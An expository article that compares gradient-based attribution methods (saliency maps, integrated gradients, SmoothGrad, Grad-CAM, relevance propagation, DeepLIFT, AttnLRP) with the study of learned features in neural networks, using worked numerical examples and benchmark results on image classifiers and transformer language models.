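# Gradient-Based Attribution and Learned Features: Two Approaches to Interpreting Neural Networks

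## Two ways to look inside a neural network

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. A programmer writes the training procedure, but the procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Interpretability research is needed because even people with access to those numbers learn almost nothing about how the network works by reading them.

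Two families of methods use the structure of neural networks to interpret them. Gradient-based attribution scores how much each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, mattered to a given output. Its best-known product is the saliency map, a heatmap laid over an image. The other family looks for learned features, which are properties of the input, such as a curved edge or a dog's snout, that the network represents in its internal layers.

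### A network small enough to work by hand

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. This function is often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is a unit that computes one such sum. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the vector of numbers that a hidden layer produces for one input is its activation. A classifier ends in one output score per class, and a final step, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

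Here is a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons and a single output score *s*:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(2*x*₁ + *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)
- *s* = 3*h*₁ + 4*h*₂

For the input (2, 1), the sum for *h*₁ is 5, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the sum for *h*₂ is −1, which ReLU sets to 0. The activation is therefore (5, 0) and the score is 15.

The gradient is the list of rates at which the score changes as each input changes slightly. It is computed by back-propagation, which works backwards from the output and is also used in training to compute corrections to the weights. The score rises by 3 for every unit of *h*₁ and by 4 for every unit of *h*₂. But *h*₂ is below its threshold, so a slight change in the inputs doesn't change it. Only *h*₁ changes, by 2 for every unit of *x*₁ and by 1 for every unit of *x*₂. The gradient is therefore (3 × 2, 3 × 1), or (6, 3). Accordingly,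 raising *x*₁ by 0.1, from 2 to 2.1, raises the score by 6 × 0.1, from 15 to 15.6.

These rates hold only close to the input. If *x*₂ goes from 1 to 4, the gradient predicts a score of 15 + 3 × 3 = 24, but the real score is 32 because the larger change switches *h*₂ on. Integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, deals with this by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral reference input, such as a black image, to the real input.

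The backward sweep computed the rates (3, 4) for the two hidden neurons before it reached the inputs. Getting derivatives for the internal parts of a network therefore takes no extra computation.

### Two meanings of "feature"

An input feature is one element of what the network receives. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, counts pixels, tabular data and words as features in this sense. A learned feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its hidden layers, either as a single neuron or as a direction in activation space, the space of all activations a layer could produce. Image classifiers give the standard example. According to *Learned Features*, from an earlier edition of the same book, their early layers pick up edges and simple textures, later ones more complex textures and patterns, and the last convolutional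 layers whole objects or parts of them. (A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of the image. The activations of one filter across all positions make up a channel.)

Writers easily switch between the two meanings of "feature". Molnar imagines a network that predicts loan defaults from dozens of columns of data, and describes the learned feature of one neuron as "a certain combination of the dozens of features", where "features" means the input columns. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field and its vocabulary, list "feature" among the overloaded terms. Some researchers now reserve it for the output of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The older, broader meaning covers any vector representation of data, whether people designed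 it or a network learned it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods up to mid-2026, defines a feature more strictly, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects the concept's expression. Suppose a simple classifier can detect "dog" from a direction in a layer, but pushing the activation along that direction doesn't change what the network does. Under this definition the direction is not a feature, though it would have qualified as one in plenty of earlier work.

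Input features are very small and mean little on their own, as Bau (2024) observes in *Salience Maps*. Everyone agrees where a pixel is, but a person can learn almost nothing from its score until many scores form a shape. Learned features are closer to the concepts people think in, but researchers have to find them first and then work out what they represent.

### Why neural networks get methods of their own

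Model-agnostic methods can be used to study a network without looking inside it. They change the inputs and record how the output changes, and they work equally well on any other kind of model. Molnar's chapter *Neural Network Interpretation* gives two reasons to look inside the network as well. First, networks learn features and concepts in their hidden layers, and people need special tools to uncover them. Second, using the gradient to explain a network takes less computation than using methods that examine the model "from the outside".

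Computing a gradient takes far fewer passes through a network than changing its inputs one at a time. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examined an image classifier that takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total. Changing each pixel in turn and running the network again takes 50,176 forward passes, plus one for the unaltered picture. Each pixel has three colour values, so testing every value separately would take 150,528 passes, plus the same extra one. One backward pass computes all 150,528 derivatives together. More generally, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) states that methods that alter the input need a number of model runs that grows at least in proportion to the number of input features, while gradient methods need one or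 a few forward and backward passes.

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of gradients, since blanking out the picture one 16-by-16 block at a time, instead of pixel by pixel, takes only 196 runs. The two methods also measure different things. Blanking out a pixel is a large change, while a derivative describes the effect of a slight one, and the two gave quite different answers in the two-neuron network above. The derivative can substitute for blanking out a pixel only where the network behaves almost linearly between the original input and the altered one.

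### Feature visualization and attribution

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a similar division between two threads forming in the young field. Feature visualization generates examples to show what a network, or some part of it, responds to. Attribution studies which part of an example is responsible for the network activating as it does. The paper also warns that the terminology was not yet settled, since some papers had called attribution methods "feature visualization".

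Researchers use attribution to explain why a network gave a particular output for a particular input, and they study learned features to find out what the network represents in general. The two approaches can highlight different parts of the same image. Zeiler and Fergus found that the fifth-layer channel that responded most strongly to a photograph of a car was detecting the lettering on the car. When they covered different parts of the photograph, however, the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest channel responded to faces while the output depended on a dog. Someone who looked only at the learned features could therefore mistake the lettering for the basis of the car classification, while someone who looked only at what affected the output would not learn that the network had detected the lettering.

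### What is explained, and by what means

The usual contrast between "gradient methods" and "learned features" combines two questions. The first is what is being explained, which may be the input or an internal part of the network. The second is how the explanation is computed, and in particular whether it uses gradients. Molnar's two reasons also combine these questions, since hidden features are something to explain and gradients, which take little compute, are a way of explaining.

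Two methods can use the same gradient to study different things. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early example, uses the derivative of a class score with respect to the image in two ways. The first makes a saliency map for a given photograph by taking the size of the derivative at each pixel, using the largest of the three colour values. The second makes an artificial image that represents the network's learned version of a class. It starts from a blank image and repeatedly changes it along the derivative to raise the class score, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. This second method uses the raw score rather than the softmax probability because the probability can be increased just by lowering other classes' scores.

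Attribution does not require gradients. In their occlusion experiments, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a picture of a pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the face was hidden but a ball was still visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". The recorded probabilities form a heatmap much like a saliency map, and the method uses only the network's outputs.

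The internal parts of a network can also be studied with or without gradients. To visualize a neuron, Olah and colleagues start from random noise and use the gradient to adjust the image until the neuron activates strongly. Network dissection, which David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses no gradient. According to *Learned Features*, the researchers run 60,000 images through a network, mark the regions where each channel is most active, and compare these with regions that people have labelled with one of more than a thousand concepts. A channel counts as a dog detector if its active regions overlap enough with the regions labelled "dog".

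| | With gradients | Without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| **Explains the role of input features** | Saliency map: the size of the derivative of the class score at each pixel (Simonyan and colleagues) | Occlusion: the drop in the class probability when a grey square covers each region (Zeiler and Fergus) |
| **Explains internal parts** | Feature visualization: an image adjusted until a chosen neuron activates strongly (Olah and colleagues) | Network dissection: the overlap between a channel's active regions and labelled concepts (*Learned Features*) |

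Zhang and colleagues draw a larger grid of the same kind. The columns are the input features, training data and internal components to which a model's behaviour can be attributed. The rows are three techniques for doing so, which are altering something and watching the result, taking gradients, and fitting a simple linear model. Nearly every combination has at least one published method. They conclude that research communities that regard their methods as distinct share most of their techniques and differ mainly in what they study.

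That conclusion holds well for methods that score parts already given, but less well for the search for learned features. Zhang and colleagues concede that methods based on sparse autoencoders fall outside their three techniques. An attribution method only has to rank existing parts, such as pixels or neurons, while a sparse autoencoder must first produce candidate parts, which ranking cannot do.

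### Local and global, faithful and plausible

Explanations also differ in scope. In *Methods Overview*, the corresponding chapter of his current edition, Molnar calls a method local if it explains individual predictions and global if it describes a model's average behaviour across a dataset. Saliency maps are local. Feature visualizations usually count as global because they belong to no particular input. They fit the definition awkwardly, though, since an image that maximally activates a neuron shows an extreme case, and the neuron may behave rather differently on ordinary photographs. The distinction between local and global also doesn't match the division between the two families of methods. How strongly a learned feature is active on one photograph is a local fact, and averaging attributions over thousands of photographs gives something close to a global explanation.

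A more important distinction is between faithful explanations, which reflect what the network computes, and merely plausible ones, which people find convincing. Researchers on language models sharpened this distinction in a dispute about attention, the weights with which many such models mix information from different words. Attention weights are easy to display and often look sensible. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the dispute over whether they explain a prediction was partly about whether an explanation has to be faithful to count as one.

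People can easily mistake a plausible saliency map for a correct one. In *Saliency Maps*, Molnar applies three gradient-based methods to a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a standard classifier labels "greyhound" with a probability of 35 percent. Two of the maps highlight the dog and some areas around the book. The third highlights only the book. Most people would reject the third map because a book is a poor reason to label a photograph "greyhound." They might be right, but networks do sometimes rely on irrelevant features, and one purpose of these maps is to reveal when they do. The maps for an image of a bowl of ramen are even harder to judge. One suggests that the network relied on the eggs and chopsticks, another on the egg and the upper part of the bowl, and both explanations sound reasonable. Molnar concludes that there is no ground truth to check them against.

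Learned features can be misread in the same way. Olah and colleagues generated an image for one neuron of the classifier GoogLeNet, and it contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of generated images, some without eyes, suggested that it detected fur texture instead. Real photographs supported this second interpretation, including one of a spoon that activated the neuron because its colour and texture resembled dog fur. In this case, the researchers were able to test the plausible first interpretation and reject it.

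### How separate communities formed

Interest in learned features is older than the saliency map. Barez and colleagues trace it to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can spread concepts over several units and that individual units can come to encode recognisable properties. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman followed the hidden states of a small network as it processed sentences word by word. After deep learning systems began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, research split between computer vision and language. Gradient-based saliency became the dominant approach in computer vision. Language researchers occasionally used it but mostly studied attention, individual neurons and probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a chosen concept from activations. By 2018 these researchers had their own popular workshop.

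Chris Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, during a series of articles on circuits, which are groups of learned features whose connecting weights carry out a recognisable computation. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, machine learning at the time mostly concerned image classification, and interpretability mostly concerned saliency. Olah has confirmed that he chose the name to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which faced growing scepticism. The separation between the two families was thus partly deliberate branding, and within computer vision it marked a real difference in method.

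The label marked much less of a difference after 2021, when the circuits researchers turned to language models, where another community had pursued similar aims for years. Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, drawn by the argument that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding it would lower the risk. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums. Established researchers complained publicly that the new work reinvented their tools, though some later adopted the fashionable label themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers into communities by the lead authors' backgrounds and professional networks, so their history is more about people than techniques. It does record one technical reversal, in which researchers who had defined their field against saliency brought back gradient-based attribution as a quick way to estimate which internal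 parts matter.

Barez and colleagues order the methods from correlational to causal. Behavioural tests, which use only outputs, come first, followed by input attribution and concept-based approaches, including probes, and then by mechanistic methods such as circuits and sparse autoencoders. They count an analysis as mechanistic only if it deals with the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening, that is, by deliberately changing something and observing the effect. They give input attribution about a page and list it among the topics their survey does not treat in depth, because it identifies which inputs matter but leaves out the computation between input and output.

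A method from either family can meet one condition and fall short on the other. Occlusion intervenes on the input and supports a causal claim about it, so it meets the causal condition but falls short on internals. A list of features from a sparse autoencoder describes internals, but it shows no causal role until somebody changes a feature and the output changes. Barez and colleagues note that a researcher can delete the pixels a saliency map highlights to test their role, and that attribution methods also work on hidden layers. Gradients therefore appear throughout their survey, in input attribution, in methods that trace behaviour back to training data, and in the Jacobian lens, a recent technique for decoding what a hidden layer holds.

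## How gradient-based attribution works

A linear model is easy to explain. If a class score were a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, the weight on each pixel would show how much the score depends on it. Image classifiers are far from linear, but close enough to a given photograph a linear function approximates the score well, and Simonyan and colleagues derive the saliency map from that approximation. Write *S* for the score, *I*₀ for the photograph and *I* for a slightly altered version of it. To first order,

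*S*(*I*) ≈ *S*(*I*₀) + *w* · (*I* − *I*₀),

where *w* is the gradient of the score at *I*₀. Its numbers do the job that the weights do in a linear model, and the saliency map displays their sizes.

Because the map leaves out the signs, it can't separate pixels that support the class from pixels that count against it. One reason to accept this for photographs is that a classifier has to recognise both a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one. Brightening the ball would lower the score in the first case and raise it in the second. Unsigned maps of ordinary photographs therefore look clearer, as *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) observes, but the sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

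The maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest, with a network trained on object labels but not positions. With five guesses per image, the boxes were wrong 46.4 percent of the time, compared with 29.9 percent for the winning entry, which was trained on positions.

### Gradient times input

A gradient measures how quickly a model's output changes as an input changes, so an input with a large gradient doesn't necessarily contribute much to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a saver's capital from two investments, *C* = 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the second investment looks much more important. But if the saver put 10,000 into the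 first and 100 into the second, the first accounts for 10,500 of the total and the second for only 1,000.

Gradient times input makes this correction by multiplying each derivative by the value of its input feature. In the two-neuron network with *s* = 3*h*₁ + 4*h*₂, the gradient at (2, 1) is (6, 3), so the attributions are 12 and 3, which add up to the score, 15. This works because the network has no constant terms. Most networks have them, and the sum can then be far from the score. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single neuron that computes ReLU(*x* − 10). At *x* = 9.9 the attribution is 0. At *x* = 10.1 the output is only 0.1, but the derivative has jumped from 0 to 1, so the attribution is 10.1.

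Multiplying the gradient by the input also means that pixels with the value 0 always get an attribution of 0. If black is 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. The maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, because an edge in the image produces an edge in the map even when the gradient has none.

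### Saturation and integrated gradients

Both methods fail when the output has levelled off, a problem known as saturation. Take *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for all larger *x*. At *x* = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though moving *x* from 0 to 2 accounts for the output's entire increase from 0 to 1.

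Occlusion, which removes inputs one at a time, doesn't always help either. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a similar network with two inputs, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), at the point (1, 1). Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1 because the other input is enough to keep it there, so occlusion would give both a score of 0.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, copes with saturation. It moves in a straight line from a reference input *x*′, which the user picks, to the real input *x*, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average for each input feature by the distance which that feature has moved:

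IG*ᵢ*(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ*] dα

Here *F* is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the real one. For the saturated function with *x*′ = 0 and *x* = 2, the point on the line is 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line, where 2α is below 1, and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the rise in the output.

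Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a real network, so the software approximates it by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the right answer, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Integrated gradients therefore takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as a plain saliency map, but still much less than blanking out every pixel separately.

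### Completeness and the choice of reference input

Users can tell how many points they need by comparing the sum of the attributions with what it should be. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the output at the real input minus the output at the reference input. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the rates of change along a path gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues also use completeness as one of the axioms that justify the method.

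The function *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ at the point (2, 3) shows what completeness adds. The output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2). Gradient times input gives 2 × 3 = 6 for *x*₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 for *x*₂, a total of 12, or twice the output. Each 6 makes sense by itself, because setting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0, but they can't both be shares of the output.

Integrated gradients from the reference input (0, 0) passes through the points (2α, 3α). The derivative with respect to *x*₁ is the current value of *x*₂, which is 3α and averages 1.5, so *x*₁ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The derivative with respect to *x*₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so *x*₂ gets 3 × 1 = 3. The total is now 6. (With only 20 points instead of the exact integral, each attribution comes out as 3.15, and the total is 5 percent too high.)

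From the reference input (1, 1), the line passes through (1 + α, 1 + 2α). The two derivatives average 2 and 1.5 along this line, and the inputs change by 1 and 2, so the attributions are 1 × 2 = 2 for *x*₁ and 2 × 1.5 = 3 for *x*₂. They sum to 5, which is again correct because the output rises from 1 to 6. But *x*₂ now has the larger attribution, whereas the two were equal from (0, 0). Both results are right because each explains the change in output from its own reference input, so a reader can't interpret the attributions without knowing which reference input was used.

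Even with a fixed reference input, completeness determines only the sum of the attributions. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, each prediction gives one equation with as many unknowns as there are input features, so infinitely many sets of attributions satisfy it. For example, the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) outputs 1 at (1, 3) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to *x*₁. Another complete method, which switches the inputs from their reference values to their real ones in every possible order and averages the results, attributes a half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues make this comparison and call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

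They advise choosing a reference input that has an output near zero and no signal of its own, such as a black image or pure noise. A near-zero output alone isn't enough. A photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" was zero, but attributions measured against it would partly reflect the alteration. With a black reference image, any black pixel in the input matches the reference and gets an attribution of 0, so the black ball disappears just as it does with gradient times input. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results by using the average frequencies of the four letters as the reference, or by using several shuffled versions of the sequence as references and averaging the attributions.

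### SmoothGrad

Saliency maps of photographs usually look speckled, with isolated bright pixels that mean nothing to a human viewer. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the gradient fluctuates when the image changes very slightly. To check, they gradually changed one image into another that people couldn't distinguish from it, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives fluctuated sharply, even though the network classified every image along the way correctly.

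SmoothGrad averages these fluctuations out:

1. Add random noise to every pixel of the image.
2. Compute the saliency map of the noisy copy.
3. Repeat with fresh noise, and average all the maps.

Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than about 50 noisy copies hardly changed the maps. The procedure can be combined with any other gradient method, including integrated gradients.

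SmoothGrad doesn't fix saturation. At *x* = 2 in the saturated function, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never moves a copy below 1, where the gradient is nonzero. Removing the speckle may also be a mistake. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, on 200 random images, and they allow that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision. If so, smoothing would make the map less faithful. The added noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range for an image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calculates that almost every SmoothGrad map contains extra noise from this source, in a proportion as high as 12.6 percent.

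### Grad-CAM

In a photograph of a cat and a dog, a map for "cat" should differ from a map for "dog". With several methods that work at the level of pixels, the two are nearly identical. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, get around this by stopping the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the channels respond to things like object parts but still keep track of position. For each channel *k*, with activations *Aₖ*, the method averages the gradient of the class score over all positions to get a single weight α*ₖ*. It then adds up the channels, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative values to zero:

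map = ReLU(Σ*ₖ* α*ₖAₖ*)

Suppose, for the class "dog", a channel that responds to snouts has a weight of 0.5 and a channel that responds to cats' ears has a weight of −0.3. Where the snout channel has an activation of 4 and the ear channel 0, the map shows 2. Where the snout channel has an activation of 0 and the ear channel 5, the sum is −1.5 and the map shows 0. The class "cat" would have different weights and therefore a different map.

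These maps have low resolution. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions, so each cell of the map covers about 16 by 16 pixels of a standard input. The maps still located objects better than plain saliency maps did. With one guess per image, boxes drawn from them were wrong for 56.5 percent of images, compared with 61.1 percent for saliency maps on the same network. They also looked much like occlusion maps but took a small fraction of the computation.

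Selvaraju and colleagues restore the detail by multiplying the coarse map by a sharp one from guided backpropagation, an altered backward pass that discards the signal at a ReLU if the signal is negative or the neuron was off. The combined map highlights a tiger cat's stripes and pointed ears and leaves out the dog beside it. It can't show evidence against a class, and its sharp edges don't guarantee that it is faithful to the network, so researchers later tested such maps on networks with randomised weights.

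### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, distributes the whole output score backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron's share of the score is called its relevance. The most common rule, the ε-rule, divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input added to the neuron's sum. The ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

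In the two-neuron network at (2, 1), the score is 15. All of it comes from *h*₁, so *h*₁ receives a relevance of 15. The sum for *h*₁ is 5, of which *x*₁ supplies 4 and *x*₂ supplies 1. So *x*₁ receives 15 × 4/5 = 12 and *x*₂ receives 3.

These are the same numbers that gradient times input produced. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same results, apart from the effect of ε, in networks whose only non-linear function is ReLU. The ε-rule therefore has the same problem with saturation in these networks. At *x* = 2 in 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), the ReLU outputs 0, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and *x* receives none.

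The methods differ for other non-linear functions because relevance propagation replaces the function's derivative with the ratio of its output to its input. The tanh function flattens out towards 1, so at an input of 3 its derivative is about 0.01 and hardly any gradient gets through. The ratio is about 0.33, so relevance still gets through. The ratio causes problems with the sigmoid function, which outputs 0.5 at an input of 0, because it becomes enormous near that point. Ancona and colleagues found that the attributions were then concentrated on a few input features. The main advantage of relevance propagation is that researchers can write a different rule for each kind of layer, and its use in transformers depends on this.

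DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, handles saturation in a single backward pass by comparing the input with a reference input. It first runs the reference through the network and records every neuron's activation, then runs the real input. In the backward pass, it replaces the derivative of each non-linear function with the change in the function's output from the reference divided by the change in its input. In the saturated function, going from *x* = 0 to *x* = 2 takes the input of the ReLU from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is −1/−2 = 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, and the attribution of *x* is 2 × 0.5 = 1, as with integrated gradients. DeepLIFT also removes the jump in attribution for ReLU(*x* − 10), giving *x* an attribution of 0.1 at *x* = 10.1.

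The table compares the methods that score individual inputs.

| Method | Change to the plain gradient | Attribution at *x* = 2 in 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | None, apart from dropping the sign | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies by the value of the input | 0 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | Averages over noisy copies | Almost 0 | About 50 |
| Integrated gradients | Averages over a line from the reference input | 1 | Usually 20 to 300 |
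| Relevance propagation (ε-rule) | Uses output divided by input at each non-linear function | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | Uses change in output divided by change in input | 1 | 1 |

DeepLIFT often comes close to integrated gradients with much less computation, but it fails where a network multiplies two of its own activations, which happens throughout language models. Ancona and colleagues give the example of ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) × ReLU(*x*₂). At (2, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference, the output is 3. DeepLIFT with an ordinary derivative for the multiplication attributes 3 to each input, for a total of 6 when it should be 3.

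### Tokens, attention and normalisation

A language model takes tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, so researchers take gradients with respect to their embeddings. An embedding is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that replaces a token in the model's first step. Researchers then reduce the gradients to one score per token. For gradient times input, they multiply each number in the embedding by its derivative and add up the products. For the plain gradient, they add up the absolute values or squares of the derivatives.

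The derivative can be computed with respect to a token's embedding, but a slightly altered embedding usually corresponds to no token, so the derivative describes inputs that the model never receives. The usual reference input, an embedding of zeros, has the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero naturally represents a word with no importance.

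Nearly all large language models are transformers, and *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies two of their components, attention and layer normalisation, as the main causes of unreliable gradient explanations. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of an activation and divides by its standard deviation, so doubling every number in the activation barely changes the result. Because scaling all the inputs together has almost no effect, the products of gradient and input sum to almost zero, and the relevance vanishes at every such layer. *XAI for Transformers* avoids this by treating the standard deviation as a constant during the backward pass.

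In attention, the model compares a query vector at each position in the text with the key vectors of other positions, and a softmax turns the results into weights. The model then multiplies these weights by the value vectors of those positions and adds up the products. Since the weights and the values both depend on the input, gradient times input counts the output twice, as it does for *x*₁ × *x*₂. The rule in *XAI for Transformers* also holds the weights fixed and sends relevance only through the values. The explanation therefore shows what the model took from each position, but not why it attended there.

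In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) pass relevance back through both factors of a product, giving half to each, so that *x*₁ × *x*₂ at (2, 3) yields 3 and 3. For the softmax, they use a linear approximation at the actual input. They let a constant term absorb some of the relevance, since a softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove that the method is equivalent to gradient times input with a few derivatives changed. For example, a programmer can implement the product rule by marking half of each product as a constant, which halves the derivative without changing the output. This version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

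### How well the special rules work

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP by replacing tokens in order of relevance. If the attributions are right, replacing the most relevant tokens first should damage the prediction faster than replacing the least relevant first. The score is the area between the curves for these two orders. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with the model Llama 2 7B, AttnLRP scored 10.93, the rule with fixed attention weights 7.85, and integrated gradients 4.05. Gradient times input, at 0.18, was barely distinguishable from random attributions, and SmoothGrad was worse than random at −2.22.

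The γ-rule favours positive contributions, which suppresses noise. On a transformer that classifies images, using it instead of the ε-rule in linear layers raised the score of the fixed-weights method from 2.53 to 6.06. Also propagating relevance through the attention weights raised the score only slightly more, to 6.19.

Arras and colleagues tested attributions on sentences where grammar determines which word should matter. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", for example, the subject, "keys", determines whether the verb is singular or plural. They used 29,000 real sentences and checked whether the subject was among the two tokens with the highest attributions. The table shows how often it was for three of the six models they tested. ALTI-Logit also divides up the output score, but it doesn't trace relevance back through the layers between attention steps.

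| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| Relevance propagation, fixed attention weights | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 87% | 69% |
| Plain gradient | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Random | 8% | 28% | 24% |

AttnLRP is clearly ahead on Llama, ties with the plain gradient on BERT and comes third on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the results differ so much between model families with such similar components. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another. All of these models are also small by current standards. The only consistent finding is that gradient times input, the natural first method to try, does poorly on all three.

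Splitting relevance equally between the two factors of a product also has a drawback, because the attributions can depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network that multiplies *x*₁ by *x*₂ first gives *x*₃ half of the relevance, so the attributions are 6, 6 and 12. A network that multiplies *x*₂ by *x*₃ first gives 12, 6 and 6. Yet both networks compute the same function, and setting any one input to 0 reduces either network's output from 24 to 0.

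You and colleagues also compared attributions on BERT with the effect of leaving out one token at a time. Attributions computed with the attention weights held fixed agreed better with this measure than AttnLRP's did, especially in the middle and later layers. This may not contradict Achtibat and colleagues, because the tests differ. Replacing tokens cumulatively, in order of relevance, tests how well a method ranks all the tokens in the text, while leaving out single tokens measures each token's effect with all the others in place. Saturation alone could make the two tests disagree, since a token with a near-duplicate elsewhere in the text looks unimportant when only one of them is missing.

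### Choosing what to explain

For an image classifier, the obvious score to explain is that of the class it chose. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary at every step. In the example about the keys, explaining the score for "are" would mix the reasons a verb comes next with the reasons it is plural. Arras and colleagues instead explain the score for the correct verb form minus the score for the other form. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, so the attributions concern only the choice between singular and plural.

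When an output has many tokens, the user must also choose which of them to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues attributed each token of a translation separately, and found that the German "und" depended mostly on "and", and "Morgen" mostly on "morning". This is manageable for a sentence, but an answer of 500 tokens yields 500 sets of attributions. They can be merged, since the log probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. However, the merged map doesn't show which input tokens affected which output tokens. Someone who wants to know why a model recommended a particular drug should explain the token that names the drug.

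Whatever the target, gradients can't pass through the step where the model picks a token, because that step is discrete. Each generated token then becomes part of the input for the next one. Suppose a word in the prompt led the model to begin its answer with "No", and the "No" then influenced the rest of the answer. When the later tokens are the target, the "No" will receive attribution, but the word in the prompt may receive very little.

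### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on transformers extends relevance propagation to parts that earlier rules missed. *Revisiting LRP* covers positional encodings, which represent each token's position in the sequence. Earlier rules ignored them and so lost some of the relevance. Other researchers want to avoid writing new rules for each architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies its rules to the graph of elementary operations that software already records to compute gradients, and processes each operation only after all the relevance due to it has arrived. *HiLRP* (2026) sorts the operations in many kinds of attention, mostly from image models, into four classes. Each class conserves relevance, so any combination of them does too.

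Methods still differ on whether relevance should pass through the attention weights. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), DAVE, a new method for image transformers, holds the weights fixed, as the 2022 rule did. *HiLRP* fixes only the denominator of the softmax. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) passes relevance fully through the weights in models that combine text with other kinds of input, and uses the result as the model runs to reduce false statements.

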